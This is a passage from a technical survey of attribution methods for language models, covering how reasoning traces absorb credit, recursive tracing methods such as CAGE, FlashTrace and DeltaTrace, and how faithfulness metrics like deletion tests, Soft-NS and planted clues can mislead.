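Scaling the scores to sum to 1 makes them easy to display but hides saturation, because a column of very small scores then looks like any other. The L2 norm discards signs, which matters most for contrastive targets because the map no longer shows which of the two tokens a word supported. Inseq's introductory guide demonstrates contrasts with a difference in probabilities, whose gradient shrinks when the model is confident. A logit difference is available as an alternative.

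### Adding up a whole response

For a whole response, Captum adds up each prompt token's scores over all the generated tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the log-probabilities instead, which gives the same ranking of prompt tokens for any one response. The total validly answers the span-level question of what made this exact text likely, but it can hide what matters to the reader.

When a score adds up effects across a whole response, opposite effects cancel. In Captum's tutorial, the prompt describes a lawyer named Dave who lives in Palm Coast, and the response lists golf, hiking and cooking as his interests. Having "Palm Coast" in the prompt instead of "Seattle" made golf more likely and hiking less likely. If the two effects were equally large, they would add up to zero, and the city would appear not to matter.

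Unexpected words dominate the total. If the prompt raises the probability of a rare name from 0.001 to 0.9, it adds 6.8 to the log-probability of the response. Raising the probability of "not" from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.59, although "not" may reverse the meaning of the sentence. Averaging Inseq's scaled scores instead gives every generated token equal weight, including commas.

Long responses make these problems worse. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses the summed log-probability to compare a model's answers with its explanations of them, which can run to 400 tokens. The paper excludes punctuation and formatting tokens to reduce noise, but the total still mixes words that matter to the argument with words that are there only for grammar. On one dataset, the average rank correlation between the scores for an answer and for its explanation was 0.42 with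 IG and 0.18 with LIME, a perturbation method. The two calculations used slightly different versions of the same model, but the gap is still a reason not to read either number as a direct measure of how honestly the model explains itself.

Explaining only the decisive token avoids these problems but requires finding that token first. Tan and colleagues asked four language models to locate the first wrong token in each failed answer. On the three benchmarks for which they report agreement rates, at least two models chose the same token in 56 to 74% of cases, and tokens within three positions of each other in 87 to 89%.

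## When the answer rests on text the model wrote

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Suppose a prompt states a price of 12 dollars and a quantity of 5. The model writes "12 × 5 = 60" in its trace and then answers "60". If someone masks the 12 in the prompt but keeps the trace, the model can still copy 60 from the trace, so the prompt's 12 gets a score close to zero. But if the prompt had stated a price of 13, the model would have written a different trace and given a different answer.

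### How much credit the trace absorbs

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on Qwen3-8B with a task that requires following a chain of variable assignments through a long text. The model answered correctly both with and without a reasoning trace. As the trace grew longer, its share of the attribution mass rose from about 80% to over 90%. The paper also measured recovery, the share of the labelled evidence found among the 10% of prompt tokens with the highest attribution scores. Recovery was 26% when the model answered directly and less than 10% when it reasoned first, which is no better than the roughly 10% expected from a random ranking.

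These figures come from a single example. The paper's main text names AttnLRP as the attribution method, but its appendix describes the method behind the recovery figures as perturbation. Neither method is integrated gradients (IG), which ran out of GPU memory on most of the paper's benchmark samples even with 400 GB. The closest figure for IG is Nguyen's 29% for the generated prefix in short answers.

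The prompt's small share of the attribution can be a correct measure of its direct effect on the answer. Treating that share as proof that the prompt didn't matter would be the self-attribution fallacy. A common workaround is to discard the trace's scores and rescale the rest to sum to 1. This raises the prompt tokens' scores without changing their order, so evidence that affected the answer only through the trace still ranks below any prompt token with a small direct effect.

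### Following credit through a graph

Walker and Ewetz (2025) propose CAGE, a recursive attribution method that passes the trace's credit on to the text the trace drew on, in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. For each generated sentence, CAGE first scores the influence of every earlier sentence, using IG, perturbation or any other method that can explain a single prediction. It then sets that sentence's negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum. The results fill a matrix $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is the share of sentence $i$'s credit that goes to the earlier sentence $j$.

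Suppose the prompt consists of sentences $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the model writes $g_1$ and then the answer $g_2$. Sentence $g_1$ draws 0.1 of its credit from $p_1$ and 0.9 from $p_2$, and $g_2$ draws 0.1 from $p_1$ and 0.9 from $g_1$. Direct attribution to the prompt discards the 0.9 on $g_1$, which leaves $p_1$ as the only source of the answer. CAGE passes that 0.9 on to the sources of $g_1$:

| Source | Direct credit | Credit through $g_1$ | Total |
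|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.19 |
| $p_2$ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.81 |

With a longer trace, credit can pass through many sentences on the way back. The matrix $A^2$ holds the credit that passes through one intermediate sentence, $A^3$ the credit that passes through two, and so on. CAGE adds them all:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because each sentence can depend only on earlier ones. The answer's row of $Y$ contains the totals for the prompt. If the answer has several sentences, CAGE adds their rows.

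### Three assumptions behind the graph

CAGE assumes that influence is never negative. If $p_1$ makes $g_1$ less likely, and $g_1$ makes the answer less likely, then $p_1$ supports the answer through two negative effects. CAGE sets both effects to zero, so it gives $p_1$ no credit for this support.

It also assumes that earlier text fully accounts for each sentence. A trace may contain a fact the model learned in training, such as the boiling point of a chemical, but the shares for that sentence must still sum to 1. The prompt therefore always receives a total credit of 1 for each sentence of the answer, even if the prompt had little influence on the answer.

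The third assumption, that influence is linear, is the hardest to defend. Multiplying shares along a path treats a sentence as a uniform mixture of its sources. Suppose $g_1$ reads "The invoice of 3 May comes to 60 dollars", with the date and most of the wording from $p_2$ but the amount from $p_1$. If the answer uses only the amount, its real source is $p_1$, yet the traced credit for $p_2$ is still 0.81. Tracing tokens instead of sentences would reduce this problem, since "60" would have its own row, but wouldn't eliminate it, because the vector at a single position also carries several kinds of information.

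Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction, not an account of the model's internal computation. They argue that raw scores multiplied along a path can grow without limit or keep changing sign. Their ablation on 100 questions from MoreHopQA, a dataset that requires combining several facts, supports this for only one of the two base methods. The ablation uses RISE, the area under the curve of the response's probability during a deletion test (lower is better).

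| Base method, Qwen3-8B | No tracing | CAGE | CAGE without normalisation | CAGE with raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 0.241 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Attention times IG | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |

With perturbation scores, normalisation accounts for about half of the gain. With attention times IG, CAGE did only slightly better without normalisation.

The paper's headline result is a 40% average improvement in attribution coverage on mathematical word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. Coverage is the share of relevant sentences whose credit lies within 50% of an equal split. The improvement depended on the base method, averaging 90% for perturbation but only 4% for IG, and coverage with IG fell slightly on two of the four models. Coverage is also higher when credit is divided evenly, which tracing tends to do whether or not the model used the sentences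 equally.

The deletion tests are better evidence. CAGE beat direct attribution in every comparison, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the word problems. For IG on MoreHopQA, tracing lowered RISE from 0.474 to 0.412 with Llama 3 8B and from 0.395 to 0.361 with Qwen3-8B.

### FlashTrace

Token-level tracing with CAGE needs a separate attribution for every generated token, which means 5,000 attributions for a 5,000-token trace. Pan and colleagues designed FlashTrace to explain a whole span of tokens at once. It doesn't use gradients. Instead, it builds on Information Flow Routes (IFR), a method that measures how much of a vector $y$ inside the model would disappear without one of its components $z$:

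$$\mathrm{prox}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z\rVert_1\big)$$

The L1 norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. If $y = (3, 4)$ and an earlier token contributed $(3, 0)$, removing that contribution reduces the norm from 7 to 4, so the token scores 3.

FlashTrace first adds up the vectors at all positions in the span $S$ and then measures each earlier token's contribution to the sum. In an attention head, token $j$ sends the same vector $v_j$ to every later position and only the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ differs, so its total contribution is

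$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

The attention weights are single numbers, so adding them takes little compute. The arithmetic on $v_j$ takes more, because $v_j$ has thousands of coordinates, but it happens once per earlier token instead of once per pair of tokens.

For a span of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while running IFR token by token took over 38 minutes. The advantage depends on the span's length. On questions from HotpotQA, another multi-fact dataset, with 2,048 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 3.6 seconds, IFR 5.1 and AttnLRP 1.2.

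Adding the vectors before scoring can make contributions cancel. Suppose a source token contributes $(2, 0)$ to one position, whose vector is $(2, 1)$, and $(-2, 0)$ to another, whose vector is $(-2, 1)$. The token gets 2 at each position when they are scored separately, but 0 when the vectors are added first, because its contributions sum to zero. Pan and colleagues mention this possibility but did not see it harm their results. They do report that FlashTrace works less well when the evidence consists of many tokens that each matter a little, and that formatting tokens can receive too much credit.

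To trace credit back through the reasoning, FlashTrace first explains the answer. It then takes the scores of the trace tokens as weights, forms a weighted sum of their vectors and explains that. If $w_I^{(k)}$ holds the prompt's scores at step $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the share of mass on the trace, the final scores are

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_I^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w_I^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w_I^{(2)} + \cdots$$

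Suppose 10% of the answer's attribution goes to the prompt and 90% to the trace, and the weighted trace's attribution goes 30% to the prompt and 70% to earlier parts of the trace. After one recursive step, the prompt's share is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.37$, and the remaining 0.63 is still on the trace. Pan and colleagues use only one recursive step in their main experiments.

### Does the recursion help?

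On chains of four variable assignments, FlashTrace recovered 76% of the evidence, compared with 25% for IFR and 23% for AttnLRP. On HotpotQA, it recovered 38%, compared with 27% for IFR and 19% for AttnLRP. Its lead on deletion tests was smaller for mathematics, where its RISE score was 0.348 and IFR's was 0.354 (lower is better).

The paper's ablation on MoreHopQA gives little evidence that recursion is responsible. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) is a version of RISE that also penalises attribution scores whose sizes don't match the drops in probability. Lower values are better on both metrics.

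| Tracing on MoreHopQA | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| One recursive step | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| Two recursive steps | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| Three recursive steps | 0.133 | 0.209 |
| Every trace token separately | 0.116 | 0.193 |

The first recursive step made RISE slightly worse and MAS slightly better, though Pan and colleagues call it a significant improvement. IFR scored 0.146 on the same dataset, so FlashTrace's advantage there must come mainly from adding up the answer's tokens before scoring. Tracing every token in the trace separately did better but took 11.2 seconds per example instead of 0.72. Tracing credit may therefore be worthwhile, but compressing the trace into one weighted sum seems to lose most of the benefit.

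The deletion tests also put the other methods at a disadvantage. The tests measure the probability of the whole response, including the trace, but the other methods explain only the answer. FlashTrace with recursion also explains parts of the trace.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, object that a few recursive steps miss evidence that reaches the answer by many weak routes. Their method, VTRACE, is for models that take both images and text. It adds up all the routes with the same matrix series as CAGE, but can weight longer routes differently. In one example, the decisive part of an image was a police officer's cap, which ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct attribution, 51st when they followed only the strongest route and 2nd when they counted every route.

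That example illustrates the argument but doesn't show how common the problem is. On MMStar, a set of questions about images, VTRACE had a RISE score of 0.180 and FlashTrace 0.204 (lower is better) when image and text tokens were ranked together. But VTRACE also scores pairs of tokens differently and adjusts the balance between image and text, so counting more routes may not account for all of the gain. When only image patches were ranked, AttnLRP, which does no tracing, scored 0.384 and FlashTrace 0.394.

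### DeltaTrace

Another way to deal with absorption is to explain the trace and the answer together. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, published in October, run the model on the same fixed response twice. The first run uses the real prompt $x_1$, and the second uses a reference prompt $x_0$ in which end-of-sequence tokens replace all the source tokens. The target is the change in the response's log-probability:

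$$\Delta F = \sum_t \big[\log P(y_t \mid x_1, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid x_0, y_{<t})\big]$$

In the price example, the prompt's 12 gets credit for making the model write "12" in the trace, even if the prompt's 12 no longer affects the answer once the trace exists.

A single reverse pass then divides $\Delta F$ among the source tokens. Like DeepLIFT, it uses ratios of changes between the two runs instead of derivatives. For a product whose factors both change, it uses their averages, marked with bars:

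$$\Delta(ab) = \bar b\,\Delta a + \bar a\,\Delta b$$

If one factor goes from 0 to 3 and the other from 0 to 4, each gets 6 of the product's 12. Every rule preserves the total this way, so DeltaTrace's scores satisfy completeness exactly.

DeltaTrace's softmax rule corrects for the way gradients shrink toward zero when a model is confident. For example, if a token has only one alternative and its probability is 0.999 with the real prompt and 0.5 with the reference, the gradient at the real prompt predicts only 1% of the change in the token's log-probability. DeltaTrace instead uses a ratio of 0.100, which multiplied by the change of 6.9 in the logit difference gives the true change of 0.69. The same rule handles saturated attention.

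However, DeltaTrace weights each part of the trace by how much that part's log-probability changes, whereas CAGE and FlashTrace weight it by its importance to the answer. DeltaTrace therefore doesn't follow a path from the prompt to the answer. If the model writes a page on an approach and then abandons it, the prompt tokens that influenced that page can receive most of the credit for the response.

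Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on the 1,243 examples that accompany FlashTrace. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on 10 of 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. The table shows a selection of the results, including the three tasks on which FlashTrace had a lower RISE than DeltaTrace. Recovery is the share of labelled evidence in the top 10% of tokens.

| Task | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | Recovery, FlashTrace | Recovery, DeltaTrace |
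|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up two keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46% | 67% |
| Look up four keys | 0.113 | 0.145 | 40% | 47% |
| Look up eight keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 8% | 14% |
| Find eight values of one key | 0.183 | 0.116 | 20% | 25% |
| MATH | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |
| MoreHopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 | – | – |

FlashTrace also had the lower RISE on the three key-lookup tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, and narrowly on a chain of ten variable assignments. Yet DeltaTrace found more of the labelled evidence on all three lookup tasks. This may be because the response also depends on tokens outside the labelled evidence, such as the names of the keys in the question, in which case different rankings would score best on the two measures. DeltaTrace has an advantage in the deletion tests because they replace tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that its reference prompt uses.

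The comparison casts doubt on some of FlashTrace's reported lead in recovery. On the four variable-tracking tasks, IFR and AttnLRP recovered an average of 79% of the evidence, FlashTrace 77% and DeltaTrace 88%. On chains of four assignments, Pan and colleagues had reported 25% recovery for IFR, but Liang and colleagues found 70% with the same 10% limit. Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens of the passage, so instructions and question words could not take up places in the top 10%. This difference probably explains much of the gap. If so, the older methods had ranked the evidence fairly well within the passage, but below other parts of the prompt.

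### Conversations with agents

The problem also arises when an AI agent talks to a user and calls software tools over many turns. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, give the example of an airline agent that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. The promise depends on the customer's health reason for cancelling, which came up five turns earlier, and on the insurance field in a booking record. Single-pass attribution gives the highest score to the turn just before the promise, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse.

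The Tokengeist method repeats the attribution turn by turn. It selects the three earlier turns with the highest scores, explains each in the same way and continues until it reaches text from the user or the system prompt. When it reaches a tool's output, it moves to the turn in which the agent called the tool. It doesn't explain the same turn twice, so the number of attributions can't exceed the number of turns.

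Tang and colleagues tested the method on 3,970 statements from 685 conversations. On the customer-service conversations, the average share of original sources found rose from 18% to 87% with two scorers based on attention weights. Recursion added between 33 and 71 percentage points, while the rule for tool outputs added at most 4 on its own.

This is strong evidence that recursion finds where information entered a conversation, but weaker evidence of how the model used it. Recursion also helped a scorer that only compares the meaning of texts, without using the model's internals, raising its share from 40% to 77%. Language models drew the reference graphs, and Tang and colleagues state that their metrics measure agreement with these annotations, not with the model's internal causes. In the customer-service conversations, GPT-4.1 had written the agent's turns, while smaller open models supplied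 the attention weights. These limits matter a great deal for claims about the agent's computation, but little to an auditor who needs to know which record to check.

### Choosing which reasoning to train on

Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, use IG for a more practical purpose. Developers often train models on long reasoning traces, which contain many repetitions and abandoned ideas. Wang and colleagues split each trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", then use IG with a padding baseline to score each token's influence on the correct answer. For a segment with $N$ tokens and scores $a_1, \dots, a_N$, they calculate

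$$\text{Strength} = \frac{\sum_n |a_n|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{Consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum_n a_n\right|}{\sum_n |a_n|}$$

Four tokens with scores of 3, −1, 2 and −2 have a strength of 4 and a consistency of 0.25. In the traces the researchers studied, 30 to 40% of segments had 80% of the total strength. The researchers keep the strongest segments until these account for 70% of the total, then drop those with a consistency above 0.8. They argue that very consistent segments tend to be superficial explanations or serious errors, while scores with mixed signs indicate reflection. During training, the model still receives the full trace but learns to produce only the selected segments.

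The table gives the average results on six benchmarks for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, and sampling picks at random according to the probabilities.

| Text the model learns to produce | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, sampling | Response length, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 44.8% | 50.9% | 16,520 tokens |
| Random segments | 45.1% | 50.8% | 15,138 tokens |
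| Everything up to the first correct answer | 46.2% | 51.0% | 15,238 tokens |
| Strong segments | 46.9% | 51.4% | 14,715 tokens |
| Strong segments with mixed signs | 46.9% | 51.7% | 13,506 tokens |

The comparison with random segments matters most, because it shows that the selection adds 1.8 points with greedy decoding and 0.9 with sampling. The scores therefore contain some useful information about the trace. In a more direct check, adding a segment that IG had marked as important raised the model's chance of answering correctly more than adding an unimportant one did.

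The interpretation of mixed signs is less certain. A segment full of saturation noise would also have high strength and low consistency, so the selection rule would keep it. The consistency filter made responses shorter but did not change greedy accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also say that IG captures a segment's indirect influence, unlike methods that remove one segment at a time, but this is only partly true. IG moves all the tokens together, so it can credit two segments that substitute for each other, and its gradients pass through the model's vectors at later positions. But it treats the later text as given, so if an early segment mattered because it led the model to write a later one, IG gives the early segment no credit for that effect.

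### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Tracing assumes that the model reached its answer through the text of the trace. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested how much of that text the answer needs. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its answer and confidence. The tests covered three models and four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science.

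Confidence usually rose in one jump instead of gradually. For gpt-oss-20b on a set of mathematics problems, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Its position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13 to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. After that point, the traces still contained expressions of doubt and checks of earlier work, but the answers stayed the same.

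They then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics by up to 5. In one condition, they changed numbers after the boundary and kept the rest of the trace intact. In the other, they cut the trace at the boundary and changed numbers before it.

| Numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
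| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The truncation test shows that the model could have given the same answer without the later text. The model still uses that text when it is present, since changing half of the later numbers in the corruption test altered the answer in 28% of runs. A high attribution score on the last restatement of a result can therefore be correct even though the model reached the result much earlier. A reader who looks only at the highest-scored tokens would miss the step that determined the result.

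The results depend on how the experiment selects and ends the traces. Scalena and colleagues kept only problems that the model got wrong without a trace and on which the trace greatly increased its confidence. This excludes the cases in which written reasoning mattered least, so redundant text may be more common overall. Forcing an answer may make a model commit to one when it would have continued to weigh alternatives. Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text could have other uses, such as helping with follow-up questions.

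Models can also reason without writing the reasoning down. Wang et al. (November 2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If a model works out the answer internally as it processes the prompt, its written reasoning may restate a conclusion it had already reached. An attribution path traced through that text can then look convincing even if it isn't how the model produced the answer.

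CAGE, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace all keep the response fixed, so none of them directly measures what would happen if the model wrote a different trace. The most direct test is to change the passage in the prompt and let the model reason again. Sampling makes traces vary by chance, so this test needs many runs with both versions of the prompt. The test measures the passage's full effect on the answer, whether or not it passes through the written text. In the price example, changing 12 to 13 would change the answer to 65, even though the fixed-trace score for 12 was close to zero.

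## How well the remedies have been tested

Rerunning a model many times on changed prompts is slow, so studies that compare attribution methods on hundreds of inputs use faster tests. Some use a form of deletion test. Others plant a clue in the input, confirm that the model depends on it, and check whether the attribution method gives it the top score.

Asking people which words look important cannot replace testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model. *ICE* (2026), a framework for testing explanations, compared its faithfulness scores with how well the explanations matched words that people had marked. The absolute correlation was below 0.04 in three models. A noisy faithfulness score would also produce a correlation near zero, but the result provides no evidence that explanations that look sensible are faithful.

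### When deletion produces strange text

When deleting a word changes a model's output, the cause may be the loss of the word or the abnormal text left behind. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often altered text is abnormal. They replaced 10 to 50% of the tokens in short film-review sentences, starting with the highest-scored. They counted an altered sentence as abnormal if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. They tested a Gemma-2B that they had fine-tuned to classify reviews and the general instruction-tuned version. The ranges cover three attribution methods.

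| Replacement for the highest-scored tokens | Abnormal, fine-tuned model | Abnormal, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–2% | 20–81% |
| Unknown-word token | 1–2% | 97–100% |
| Mask token | 0–1% | 93–99% |
| Same text, attention to the tokens blocked | 0% | 63–81% |
| Words from an editor model | 0–2% | 1–11% |

Fine-tuning on labels makes a model less sensitive to odd wording, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out, so the fine-tuned model's low figures don't mean that a sentence full of mask tokens is normal text.

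Their remedy is the editor in the last row, a second language model they trained to fill gaps so that the text fits a given label. The attribution method picks the top 10% of tokens, the editor rewrites them to fit the classifier's second most likely label, and the classifier then classifies the result. If the prediction doesn't flip, the share of tokens rewritten rises by 10 percentage points at a time, up to 50%. A more faithful method should need fewer tokens rewritten to flip the prediction.

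This made the comparison more stable. For the instruction-tuned model, the ranking of attribution methods varied a lot between erasing, masking and blocking attention, but was similar across three editors. For the fine-tuned model, all the replacement methods gave similar rankings. The table shows the average percentage of tokens that one of the editors rewrote, where lower is better.

| Method | Fine-tuned, short reviews | Fine-tuned, long reviews | Instruction-tuned, short reviews | Instruction-tuned, long reviews |
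|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 41.4 | 42.1 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 |
| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5 | 32.7 | 40.8 | 43.1 |
| IG, zero baseline | 45.7 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 45.4 |

Integrated gradients (IG) did little or no better than random choice, but the study put it at a disadvantage by using only five steps and an unusual way of contrasting two labels. For gradients and erasure, the study subtracted one label's effect from the other's. For IG and the perturbation method KernelSHAP, the two methods that ended up near random, it scaled each label's vector of token scores to a length of 1 before subtracting. If two tokens score 4 and 2 for one label and 2 and 1 for the other, plain subtraction gives 2 and 1, but scaling first gives 0 and 0.

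Because the test relies on an editor, it partly measures where a label is easy to flip by rewriting. If "very" is masked in "a very good film", the editor can fill the gap with "not" and flip the label, so an attribution method gets credit for choosing "very" whether or not the classifier relied on it.

### Metrics that reward high scores

Another way to soften deletion is to make it random. *ReAGent* (2024), which proposes an attribution method for generative models, helped to popularise two metrics that do this. Both scale each attribution score to between 0 and 1 and treat it as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each token with that probability and gives a method a higher score when the output stays close to the original. Soft-NC removes each token with that probability and gives a higher score when the output changes a lot.

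Both metrics favour methods whose scores are high across the board. A method that gives every token 0.9 keeps 90% of the text in one test and removes 90% in the other, so it can do well on both without ranking anything. Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

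For example, squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.4 lowers their average from 0.6 to 0.4 but keeps their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of $\pi$ and report the area under the curve. The table shows the effect on Soft-NS for long film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Only the order within each column is comparable. Value Zeroing blanks out one token's representation at a time, and Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

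| Method | Words kept, original metric | Soft-NS, original | Soft-NS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Correcting the metric moved random scores from second place to last, and attention weights and Value Zeroing from the bottom to the top. The uncorrected version had ranked random scores above IG, so it was clearly not measuring what it was meant to measure. Any earlier result based on it, possibly including HETA's large lead on Soft-NC, needs to be repeated.

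The corrected metrics support Grad-ELLM less than its averages suggest. It had the best average Soft-NC on Llama, 0.919 against 0.887 for DeepLIFT, but one of the five datasets, a set of yes-or-no questions, produced values several times larger than the others. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, while Value Zeroing and attention weights both average 0.57. Huang and Chan also used these same metrics to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines, separately for each model and dataset. When they froze the attention weights during the test, so that the model could not redirect attention after losing a token, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of nine on Llama.

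Three gradient methods, IG, gradient times input and DeepLIFT, all scored below random on corrected Soft-NC with Llama 3.1 70B. On the smaller models, most methods beat random only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. The correction equalises how much text is removed, but the test still replaces embeddings with zeros, so the inputs remain artificial.

### Planted clues in classifiers

Testing with a planted clue avoids having to choose what replaces a removed token. In their 2021 experiment on film reviews and toxic comments, Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of clue: a single token, a token that counts only if another is present, and a pair whose order decides the label. The paper lists eight configurations of IG, and its results add a padding baseline. The table gives the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked ones, averaged over the nine combinations of clue and dataset. For the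 LSTM, an unknown-word token replaces the mask.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| IG on the logit, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| IG on the logit, mask | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| IG on the logit, padding | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| IG on the probability, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| IG on the probability, mask | 0.43–0.46 | 0.80 |
| IG on the probability, padding | 0.27 | – |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |

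On BERT, the baseline and the target score mattered more than the number of steps, since increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 changed little. The two zero-baseline rows have the same results as gradient times input on BERT for every clue and dataset. Normalisation may explain this. If it cancels the scaling along the path, the gradient at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way is $1/\alpha$ times the gradient at the end. Averaging then multiplies every token's gradient-times-input score by the same number, so IG cannot change the ranking.

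These models are small and old, and the reversal between BERT and the LSTM suggests that neither column can be safely applied to a current model. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) later moved the planted clue into the prompt. They gave models several examples that fit two rules and one that fits only one of them. If "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number. If "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", the rule must be to add two. A faithful attribution method should give that last example a high score.

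Ye and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the tasks, then tested the attribution methods only on questions that the models answered correctly. Erasing one example at a time found the decisive one most often. The plain gradient norm was usually the best gradient method, and IG was the worst on all six tasks. However, IG was used to explain the probability of the answer, while the other methods explained the difference between that answer and the one the wrong rule would give. IG's scores therefore reflected everything that made the answer likely, not just the choice of rule.

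Gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model to name the decisive example worked better on larger models but worse with longer lists of examples.

### Needles in long prompts

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues adapted a standard test of long-context retrieval. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated text and asked the model for the password. The names are invented, so the answer can't come from the training data. The hit ratio is the share of attribution mass on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question.

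The table shows the results for Mistral 7B. The AT2 method learns how to weight attention scores. The last two columns, derived from the hit ratios, give the average score of a relevant token divided by that of an irrelevant one.

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Relevant / irrelevant, 1,000 | Relevant / irrelevant, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
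| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

Much of the collapse in attribution that Zhang and colleagues report for long prompts is dilution. With ten times as much text, even tiny scores on irrelevant tokens add up to most of the total. For every method in the table, the relevant tokens stood out more at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000, although on Llama 2 the gradient norm's ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.2 between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. The hit ratio also doesn't measure whether the password is among the ten highest-scored tokens, which is what a reader who looks only at those tokens needs to know.

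The model also uses text other than the planted sentence. The hit ratio gives full credit for the question and system prompt, so a method could score 100% by highlighting "Your answer is:" and missing the password. The unrelated text cannot reveal the password, but it may still affect the model's probability of writing it, for example by drawing attention away. Zhang and colleagues checked that the answers were correct, but this doesn't show that the unrelated text had no effect. A stricter test would remove that text in pieces and measure what changes.

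Their own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), adds an adjustable number $\alpha_i$ to every attention score that token $i$ receives, in all heads and layers. It then adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$L(\alpha) = -\log p_\alpha(y \mid x) + \lambda\sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $p_\alpha$ is the probability of the answer with the added biases and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The first term favours attention to tokens that make the answer likely, and the second penalises large biases. A token's learned bias is its score. ABO thus finds tokens whose emphasis would support the answer, which may differ from those the unmodified model relied on.

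The published objective also has no finite optimum. Adding the same number to every bias leaves the attention weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences, but making that number very negative shrinks the penalty towards zero. The scores must therefore depend partly on where the optimisation starts and stops, and Zhang and colleagues do report that results vary between runs.

Their pruning test is better evidence for ABO because it uses real questions and depends on the ranking. They removed the lowest-scored 95% of tokens from long documents and asked Qwen3-14B to answer from what was left. Accuracy was 51.2% with ABO, 36.2% with AT2 and 10.1% with the gradient norm. When they removed only half the tokens, all of these methods scored between 79 and 82%, so the test barely separated them. Neither comparison included IG, which is often missing from tests on larger models,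 partly because of the memory it needs. *ICE* left it out for models with 7 billion parameters or more for this reason.

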